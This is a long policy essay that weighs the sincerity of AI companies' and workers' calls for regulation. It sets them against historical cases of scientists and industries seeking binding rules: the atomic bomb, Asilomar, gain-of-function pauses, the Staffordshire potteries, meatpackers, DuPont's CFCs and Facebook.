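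| It keeps a promise once the promise becomes expensive | Mixed. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests. |
| It accepts a cost before any law requires it | Yes, but a small one. Anthropic's training delay probably set back dangerous capabilities by days. |
| Employees oppose their own employer's lobbying | Yes. Some backed SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI staff pledged money against Leading the Future in 2026. |
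| Employees give up money or a career | Rarely. Coxon resigned, but nearly all the signatories stayed. |

The evidence of sincerity is stronger for the employees than for the companies. The employees' most clearly sincere acts were directed against their employers, so they are hard to explain as efforts to help the companies. Anthropic's record is the most mixed, because it has supported stricter state laws than its competitors have but also circulated a federal draft that would have overridden such laws.

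It would be useful evidence if a frontier company publicly backed a rule that would clearly end its lead, but none has yet. One such rule would be a strictly enforced limit on model capability, set just above the best model available, which would let every rival catch up. OpenAI's November memo proposes capability limits but does not specify their level or enforcement.

### A good rule from mixed motives

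In June 2026 Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to regulate a different industry, the companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, they wanted the law to require these companies to screen their orders and keep records of them, because AI was making it easier to design biological weapons. Dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security signed too.

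The chief executives had very little to lose by giving this warning. Other companies would pay for the screening, although AI had helped to create the danger. If the screening worked, AI companies would also face somewhat less pressure to restrict the biological information their models provide.

Some sellers of synthetic DNA, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Their support looks more impressive because they would bear the cost of required screening. But sellers already do some screening voluntarily, and a company that screens carefully would gain if the law raised careless competitors' costs by making them do the same.

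The rule is still probably good. Someone who wants to make a weapon will look for a seller that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening fails to stop the people it is meant to stop. The case for making it compulsory would be just as strong if every signatory had been thinking only of profit.

The same approach works for AI. Congress can accept a company's warning but reject its draft. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress can ask whether small developers could afford to comply, who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether officials could tighten the rules as AI improves. Anthropic's October draft does badly on the last two questions, whatever the company intended.

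## When did scientists win binding limits on their own work?

American scientists have asked for limits on dangerous work in their own fields several times since 1945. The best-known cases concern the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Binding rules followed in all three fields, though some were not the rules the scientists wanted. In each case, the federal government already owned or paid for most of the work.

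### The bomb and the Army's bill

In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, seven scientists led by the physicist James Franck wrote to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, about its consequences. They worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Their *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), better known as the Franck Report, predicted that America could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic facts. It also predicted that, without international control, an arms race would begin as soon as America revealed the weapon. The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed showing the bomb to other countries first, in a desert or on a barren island.

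In July Leo Szilard, who was also one of the seven, and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

Neither appeal changed anything. In June, four senior physicists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. The US Army Air Forces bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

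The petitioners could not appeal to the public or to Congress, because the project was secret. The science writer Daniel Garisto reports that Franck had complained in April about a possible conflict between the oath of secrecy and "our conscience as citizens and human beings". The petitioners' colleagues were also divided. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 37% wanted an experimental demonstration first, and 15% wanted whatever use was militarily most effective. Only 2% wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it.

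After Hiroshima the scientists were famous and could speak in public. On 3 October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have put atomic energy under a commission on which military officers could sit, and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Many project scientists wanted Congress to reject the bill in favour of civilian control, freer exchange of scientific information and an effort at international control.

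Groves supported the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading administrators of wartime science. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, according to Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. The younger scientists organised across the project's four main sites and sent people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that their protests flooded the House committee handling the bill and some scientists were talking about breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

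Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. In December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a bill much closer to what the scientists wanted. Truman signed an amended version, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946, ten months after the fight began. In 1947 a commission of five civilians took over the laboratories, the weapons programme and all the country's fissile material.

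Historians agree that the scientists mattered. Donald Strickland, whom Garisto quotes, called their campaign "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, describes them as a formidable lobby that found allies in the Senate, especially McMahon, who wanted to make his name. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes May-Johnson's defeat to fear that it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists had pressed hardest. Some of Truman's officials also objected that the bill would leave the president too little control over the commission. The scientists probably could not have stopped the bill without allies in the Senate and the administration, but if they had not campaigned, it might have passed in October before many people had read it.

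The scientists had much less control over the law that replaced it. In February 1946 Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein writes that the leak wrecked the campaign against secrecy, although Groves wasn't very worried about the ring. In April the Senate committee gave the military a formal advisory role and created a legal category of secret nuclear information, "restricted data". The House then made death the maximum penalty for betraying this information, which was harsher than the ten-year sentences the scientists had mobilised against.

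This case is often cited as a precedent for researchers who want limits on their own work, but it fits only in part. The scientists wanted to limit how soldiers could use their discoveries, and wanted fewer limits on research. The AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow the research itself, which would affect them more directly.

### International control

The scientists failed to achieve their larger aim, an agreement between countries. In March 1946 a group of advisers that included Oppenheimer proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect every plant using large amounts of it. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, added that countries should agree in advance on the punishment for violations, with no veto in the Security Council. He also said America would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown it was not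 building any. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, wanted America to disarm first and each country to police itself.

By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight. In the meantime, the United States had exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and the Soviet Union had been secretly trying to build its own. The Soviets tested one in August 1949, about when Franck's committee had expected. Oppenheimer resented Baruch's changes and thought they would make the plan fail. Wellerstein is kinder to Baruch, because later arms control efforts ran into the same questions of inspection and penalties that Baruch wanted to settle first. Wellerstein also doubts that any amount of good faith would have persuaded Stalin.

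The Soviet test also led to the scientists' next defeat. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Other physicists, including Edward Teller and Lawrence, lobbied for it. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Unlike Szilard in 1945, the committee had official standing, access to secrets and unanimous agreement. But by then the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, and the president could find respected scientists on either side.

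### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off.

In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. They wrote an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, they asked researchers to stop experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines.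 NIH had set up the committee by October.

Many scientists protested the letter, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No accident had happened, and no company yet depended on the technique, although Stanford applied for a patent on it that November.

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should replace the moratorium. Watson had changed his mind and now opposed restrictions, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who feared that provisional advice would become law. Lawyers at the meeting warned that a laboratory could face ruinous lawsuits if its organisms hurt somebody, which made the participants take the issue more seriously. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions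 matched the danger. Researchers would do riskier work in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and would postpone the most dangerous experiments.

NIH turned this into guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. They were binding because NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke them. In 1981 it withdrew grants from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval.

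Asilomar's critics think the scientists had too much control. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), argued that the organisers reduced a wide public question to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the engineering of human beings. The agenda was that narrow, but a wider one might have produced no agreement in four days, and the narrow one produced rules that NIH could enforce.

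### Biologists against a law

Many biologists turned against binding rules once other people began to write them. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. In February 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied the NIH guidelines to every laboratory in the city, however it was funded. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject that year. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research, including at companies.

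The American Society for Microbiology organised a lobbying campaign, and 137 scientists at a conference that June signed an open letter warning Congress against legislation. Watson publicly opposed legislation too. Stanley Cohen, another signatory of the 1974 letter, sent results to NIH that suggested bacteria could join DNA from different species without human help, and opponents of the bills used them effectively. Kennedy dropped his support for his own bill in the autumn. Congress passed none of the other bills, and NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines from the end of 1978.

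The biologists had a respectable reason for turning against a law, because the danger looked smaller than it had in 1974. Specialists meeting in June 1977 had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacterium could not easily become an epidemic germ. NIH could also revise guidelines in months when the evidence changed, while Congress might have taken years. But the biologists also wanted to keep control of their own field, and it is hard to tell how far each motive drove them. Fifty years on, recombinant techniques have caused no known epidemic, which supports the biologists' judgement of the danger but not necessarily their opposition to a law.

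No law bound companies outside places such as Cambridge. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines. In 1978 it was racing a Harvard team to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard researchers needed the highest level of containment and had to take their work to Porton Down, a military laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines restricted far less, and announced their success that September. The choice of method probably mattered more than who funded each team. Still, the race is an early example of a cautious team going abroad for permission while a competitor carried on at home.

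Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily, and NIH offered to review their plans. British regulations made in 1978 required anyone who wanted to do this kind of work, including companies, to notify the authorities. America's reliance on voluntary compliance by companies was therefore a choice.

The gap still exists. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the 1976 guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general. Under the draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, whoever funds it. For institutions that take none, NIH asks the public to suggest ways of "encouraging voluntary compliance".

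### The pause on risky virus research

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments in January 2012 to give others time to debate them, and resumed a year later. The US government continued to fund the work but added extra reviews, which Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* (2013).

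Critics continued to object. In May 2014, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) invoked the Nuremberg Code in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Under the Code, the post-war standard for medical experiments, a study that endangers human life must offer humanitarian benefits that no safer study could. They also estimated the risk from the record of American laboratories at the relevant safety level, which had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998^100). If one infection in ten then spread widely, a programme of this size would have a nearly 2% chance of starting an epidemic, possibly a global one.

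Three embarrassing accidents came to light that summer. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory near Washington, and the CDC admitted that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1.

On 14 July eighteen scientists and other experts published a short statement as the Cambridge Working Group (2014); many more signed later. They noted that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. They said that experiments creating potential pandemic viruses "should be curtailed" until there was a quantitative and credible assessment of the risks, the benefits and safer alternatives (quoted in RT Magazine, *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens*). They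 suggested starting with a modern version of Asilomar. Other virologists, including the leaders of both ferret teams, formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which held that existing laboratories and rules were safe enough.

On 17 October the White House announced that the government would stop funding new projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. NIH wrote to the leaders of about 18 projects, then let several resume.

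The pause came three months after the statement, but the accidents are a serious rival explanation. Critics had been objecting since 2011 without stopping the funding, and the White House mentioned the recent incidents when it announced the pause. The working group's statement also opened with them. But nobody had engineered the anthrax, smallpox or flu involved. Alone, the accidents were a reason to secure samples and train staff better, and the government did order laboratories to check their stocks. Officials still needed an explanation of why careless handling of existing germs was a reason to stop making new ones, and the critics had been giving one for years. The scientists' campaign probably led the government to pause the creation of new germs, though the accidents probably determined when it did so.

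The pause ended in December 2017, after a contractor produced the risk assessment and an advisory board recommended a new review system. The government then approved funding for work by both researchers whose ferret experiments had started the argument. The critics had won a delay and a review process but had not ended the experiments.

### From a pause to a ban

After the Covid pandemic, suspicion that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan made the subject political. In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the reviews, though less than it first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, by then the best-known critic of the experiments, gave those rules an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

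A year later President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a stricter policy within four months. The policy took more than fourteen months and, by coincidence, became public on 28 July 2026, the day AI workers released *Pacing the Frontier*.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal money for experiments that could seriously harm society and have a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent panel must review any proposal that might come close to meeting those criteria. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to payment under the False Claims Act, the anti-fraud law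 that pays whistleblowers. A technician who reports that a laboratory lied on its forms might therefore earn a reward, which California's SB 53 does not offer AI workers.

Scientists who had wanted stricter rules did not all like the result. Lipsitch said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials applied it (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology, which had fought the bills of 1977, says it supports "a robust oversight process" (ASM, 2026), but it objected that the categories were so broad that the ban would weaken the country's defences against disease. Twelve years after the Cambridge Working Group asked for experiments to stop until someone had measured the risk, an administration with its own reasons went much further.

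Private laboratories remain outside this policy too. Stopping the research at all American organisations requires "additional statutory action", according to a footnote. Trump's order had set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal money, according to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, but under the policy a working group will only explore the question. The ban also excludes most research done purely on computers, including designing new germs with software, unless it involves a country or organisation on the government's list of concerns.

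### The cases side by side

| What scientists asked for | Of whom | Main opponents | What else was happening | Rule and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the bomb without a warning or published terms (1945) | Secretary of War, president | Groves, senior scientific advisers | War and secrecy | None |
| Civilian control and freer research (1945–46) | Congress | Army, Bush, Conant | Fame after Hiroshima, then a spy scare | Atomic Energy Act, 10 months |
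| International control (1945–46) | US government, United Nations | Soviet government, American hawks | Start of the Cold War | None |
| A halt to some DNA experiments, then guidelines (1974) | Colleagues, NIH | Watson (from 1975), Lederberg | A new technique, no accident | Voluntary halt at once, NIH guidelines after 23 months |
| A halt to making pandemic viruses until someone assessed the risk (2014) | Research funders and institutions | Many virologists | Three laboratory accidents | Funding pause, 3 months |

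Five cases are too few to prove a cause, and they are the famous ones, which makes success look more common than it is. An accident helped in 2014, but biologists succeeded without one in 1974. Respected scientists opposed every request except perhaps the first appeal for a moratorium in 1974, and even that drew protests, so agreement among scientists doesn't explain the pattern either.

In each success, the United States government could impose the rule on nearly everyone doing the work without first overcoming opposition from an industry that wanted to continue. In 1946 it owned the reactors, the uranium plants and the bombs, and in 1974 and 2014 it paid for most of the research. The failures concerned a war, in which Washington had strong reasons to go ahead, and a foreign government, which it did not control.

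### Why funding worked on universities

A funder has power over an institution that risks losing much more than it could gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a university receives $400 million a year from NIH and a forbidden experiment would bring it $2 million. If NIH catches only one violation in 50 but then withholds a year's money, the expected penalty is $8 million, four times the gain. NIH has rarely been so severe, and Cline lost only part of his funding. But the possible loss is large enough that a dean would tell a researcher to stop without calculating the odds.

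An AI company, by contrast, may have more to gain from leading in AI than from federal contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, while a lead in AI may be worth many billions. Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use even after Trump ordered federal agencies to drop its products. A company willing to lose federal business over a principle would presumably also give it up to keep competing.

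In *Nature* in 2008, Berg wrote that most of the people at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely. He thought a similar agreement would be much harder to reach by then, because so many biologists had gone to work for companies. Nearly all the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies, and the chief executive of the company that employs the largest group of them also signed.

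The biologists also had less to lose by waiting. The full moratorium lasted seven months, during which Berg and his colleagues kept their salaries and laboratories and could work on something else. A rival might have beaten them to a discovery, which matters a great deal to scientists, but the institutions they worked for were not at risk. An AI company that stopped training new models for seven months would still have to pay for its chips and might never recover its position.

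The biologists' requests were also easier to carry out. The 1974 letter described the experiments to stop clearly enough that any competent researcher could tell whether a planned experiment was covered. The Cambridge Working Group named a kind of virus and a condition for resuming the work. The AI workers ask for tools that nobody has built, to be used at a time they do not specify, so an official who wanted to comply would first have to work out what the request requires.

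American rules on biology didn't bind foreign rivals either, so foreign competition is less of a difference between biology and AI than it seems. In the 1970s, after signing a treaty banning biological weapons, the Soviet Union set up a secret programme to develop them with the new genetic techniques. Hardly anyone in the West knew about it, so American biologists never had to explain why they should stop while the Soviets went on. AI workers are often asked that question about China.

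This suggests that Asilomar, the precedent people usually mention, is a poor guide for AI. The Atomic Energy Act is closer to what AI workers would need, because it applied to everyone. Congress took control of fissile material, which every nuclear bomb needs, and made it illegal for private companies to own it, rather than attaching conditions to scientists' grants. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, though a government would find them much harder to control, since companies already own millions and use them for many other things.

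The Act was also unusually easy to pass because there was not yet a private nuclear industry to lobby against it. Companies later asked to build nuclear power stations, and in 1954 Congress rewrote the law to let them own reactors under licence.

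## When did industries ask to be regulated?

Congress had no private industry to fight when it took control of atomic energy in 1946. AI already has a private industry, so a closer comparison is with established companies that asked to be regulated. Some English potteries did so in the 1860s, as did American meatpackers from the 1880s, the makers of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1986 and Facebook in 2019.

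### Child labour in the potteries

In the early 1860s, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, sent the British government a memorial, or formal petition, about the children who worked in their trade. The firms deplored the harm to the children but said they could not prevent it "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". They concluded that "some legislative enactment is wanted". Marx quotes this conclusion in *Capital Volume One* and dates the memorial to the beginning of 1863, while Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* places it "apparently in 1862". The Children's Employment Commission, which was investigating trades outside the Factory Acts, printed the memorial in its first report.

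The pottery owners wanted a law because only some employers would consent to an agreement, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. The AI workers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave much the same reason for going to a government. But the pottery owners asked for a law outright, and they would have to obey it themselves.

About 11,000 children and young people worked in the potteries, 4,500 of them aged eight to twelve. Boys called mould-runners carried newly shaped plates into drying stoves. Lord Shaftesbury, a longtime campaigner for factory laws, told the House of Lords that a doctor had measured 120, 130 and 148 degrees Fahrenheit in three of these stoves (Hansard). The working day ran from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m., and sometimes until 8 or 9 p.m.

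Owners had limited control over the boys' hours because the adult potters hired the boys. Many of the men idled at the start of the week and made up the time with very long days at the end. The owners said they could not stop this without risking unrest, so a law would help them against their own workmen as well as their competitors.

Marx used the memorial to argue that an individual capitalist's good or ill will makes little difference, because competition forces all of them to behave alike. He added an example from Blackburn, where cotton manufacturers had agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period ending in 1871. The richer firms used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for the campaign.

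### The law the potters got

In July 1863 the government still had no plan to legislate for the potteries (Hansard). Eleven months later it brought in a bill to extend the Factory Acts to six trades, including pottery and match-making. Charles Adderley, a Staffordshire MP, said the pottery manufacturers were the first to seek such restrictions on their own trade. He called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad".

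The manufacturers supported the principle of the bill but wanted different rules. The half-time system in the Factory Acts let children start work at eight, but limited them to six and a half hours of work a day and required three hours of school, as UK Parliament explains. The manufacturers wanted to ban work before the age of ten and then apply something like the law for mines, which allowed full-time work from that age. One of them, the MP William Copeland, would have limited older children to seven and a half hours.

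The manufacturers' plan was stricter than the bill for children of eight and nine but looser for many of the others. It also relied on school rules already used in the mines, which a school inspector called a complete failure in the mining districts of Staffordshire and Shropshire. When Lord Ingestre, who spoke for the manufacturers, announced that he would oppose the half-time system, The Spectator accused him of trying to defeat the most useful part of the bill. Parliament kept the half-time system, phasing it in for children of eleven and twelve, and passed the Act that summer.

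In 1867 a manufacturer wrote that 19 out of 20 earthenware makers, himself included, had opposed the Act at first, and that the same share would now be unwilling to lose it. The commission had counted 180 pottery factories in North Staffordshire, according to a local history page, *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*. If he was even roughly right, only about nine of them supported the Act at first, so most of the 26 firms that had asked for a law must have opposed the one they got.

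The owners had warned that many of the required changes to their equipment were impossible. Marx writes that every such impossibility vanished within sixteen months. New stoves were cooler and used less fuel, and the cost of making earthenware did not rise. Exports in 1865 were £138,628 above the average of the previous three years. This is weak evidence, because the American Civil War, which had depressed sales to an important market, ended that spring. But the Act clearly did not ruin the trade, even though it did not bind foreign potteries. Poor families lost some income, since half-time work paid less and a mould-runner's three shillings or so a week mattered to them.

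The Act reduced the harm it was aimed at, young children working very long days in great heat, but did much less about the lead in the glaze. The potteries still had hundreds of reported cases of lead poisoning a year in the late 1890s, and the government had to make further rules.

### Meatpackers and their inspectors

In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), the historian Gabriel Kolko called the big meatpackers "warm friends of regulation", especially when it mostly affected their small competitors (quoted in Carney, *Book of the Week*). He was disputing the account in American schoolbooks, which usually credit the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 to Upton Sinclair, whose novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's packinghouses. Sinclair himself had written that federal inspection began "at the packers' request" and at public expense (Econlib, 2010).

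Kolko thought the European export market mattered more than reformers did. Germany and other countries banned American pork between 1879 and 1881, citing diseases such as trichinosis, which people catch from worms in undercooked pork. *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) reports that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The large packers hesitated to support inspection at first because asking for it might suggest that their meat was unsafe. They supported it once they saw that a government stamp could reopen foreign markets and reassure customers at home.

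Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1891. Inspection was compulsory for exports and optional for meat sold between states, and taxpayers paid for it. Exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900. Others besides the big packers pressed for the law. Economist Gary Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* links it to local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the packers' cheap refrigerated beef.

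The events of 1906 fit Kolko's account less well. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection of all meat sold between states, at the packers' expense. The packers fought his bill, and their allies in the House of Representatives rewrote it so that taxpayers would pay. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers, told the House they didn't mind any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms had an advantage because nobody inspected them or condemned their diseased animals.

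Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, agrees with Kolko that the law favoured large firms but finds no instance of them lobbying for a government-enforced cartel. He says they were defending themselves against other people's proposals. The writer Deborah Blum, whom Klein quotes in an article for History.com, says the packers agreed to the law under pressure, after President Roosevelt had used an official report on their plants "as a bludgeon" and they had begun to lose contracts. These accounts are compatible, because the packers wanted inspection in 1891 and in 1906 accepted a stronger version once they could no longer avoid it and someone else would pay.

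Small packers probably suffered. Newman reports that the number of firms selling meat between states fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. If the Department of Agriculture decided that a firm was too small to justify an inspector, the firm had to stop selling across state lines. Profits at Armour, one of the largest packers, rose from 6% to more than 9% of its net worth over the same years. But a packer that left interstate trade had not necessarily closed, because the federal law didn't cover meat sold within one state. Congress didn't fill most of that gap until 1967. The figures on small firms also come largely from the packers' trade paper.

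Whether meat became safer is harder to establish. Inspectors condemned visibly diseased animals and enforced cleanliness, but they couldn't see bacteria, and the government did not require routine bacterial testing until the 1990s. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks refrigeration and competition would have reduced the danger anyway. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode are much more favourable in *Arresting Contagion* (2015), crediting the federal Bureau of Animal Industry with eradicating devastating animal diseases and improving human health (summarised in Lamoreaux and Coclanis, *Roundtable Review*, 2019). Their best evidence covers the whole system of animal disease control, including a later campaign against tuberculosis in cattle, so it can't show how much the 1906 Act achieved alone.

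### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the danger. In 1975 newspaper advertisements, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

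The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, while European governments did much less. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on other uses in 1980, companies that made or used CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the limits. The EPA did not adopt them, and DuPont cut back its research on substitutes.

In September 1986 the Alliance changed its position and supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. DuPont soon endorsed a limit on worldwide emissions. Both still opposed rules for the United States alone.

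Science was only part of the reason. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but by September 1986 nobody had shown that CFCs caused it, and the Alliance denied that current emissions were an immediate threat. Fear of American rules fits the timing better. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984, and the settlement required the agency to decide on further limits. The companies had already learned from the aerosol ban that an American rule could leave foreign producers unrestricted.

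DuPont could also hope to sell substitutes. It said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if there was a market. They would cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in a 1997 article that the prospect of these sales shaped DuPont's strategy. Some European officials suspected that the company was already hiding substitutes, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected this in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The prospect of sales helps to explain why DuPont was willing to support a limit, but not why it waited until 1986, since it had known of the main possible substitutes since the 1970s.

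Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, much more than the Alliance had asked for. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a producer could not avoid the limits by moving to one of those countries and exporting from there.

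On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused three senators' request to honour the company's 1975 promise, saying that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had also thinned over the populated northern hemisphere, and attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine from man-made chemicals. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Neither the law nor the market had changed much in those twenty days, so the new evidence best explains the decision. But stopping cost DuPont less than it would have in 1975, because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and a treaty was about to restrict its competitors.

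Customers paid more for refrigerants and for equipment that could use them. Limiting the supply of CFCs also raised their price, which would have given producers a windfall, so Congress taxed them from 1990. Richer countries set up a fund, now worth billions of dollars, to help poorer ones switch to substitutes.

Governments strengthened the treaty several times, and industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. In a United Nations assessment published in January 2023, scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The harm fell, but many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce as well.

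### Facebook asks for new rules

On 30 March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in the *Washington Post*, "I believe we need a more active role for governments and regulators." He asked for rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the right to move one's data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the European Union's, and he preferred a common global framework to rules that vary by country and state.

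Facebook had good reason at the time to expect new rules whether or not it asked for them. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and fined it $5 billion that July. Two weeks before the article appeared, a gunman had livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook.

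Facebook opposed several proposed rules. In 2018 it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a proposed California privacy law, then withdrew its support after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Trade groups it belonged to wanted a federal privacy law that would override California's. NetChoice, another trade group whose members included Facebook (by then renamed Meta), later fought the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to protect children from certain harms. The Senate passed that bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

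Section 230 of a 1996 law protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. In March 2021, Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems and thousands of moderators. He said smaller platforms should not face the same standard, which partly answers the charge that he wanted to burden them, but a competitor that grew large would have to meet it.

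By the end of 2025 Congress had passed neither this proposal nor a general privacy law. The closest attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. It would have overridden many state laws, giving companies the uniformity they wanted, but that uniformity had become one of the main obstacles to passing any privacy law. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a Californian, objected that the bill protected people less well than California's law did. The full House never voted on it.

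Congress did pass two narrower laws. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, a major competitor of Facebook, or see it banned in the United States. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Meta supported the second law, which covers only a small part of what Zuckerberg had asked for.

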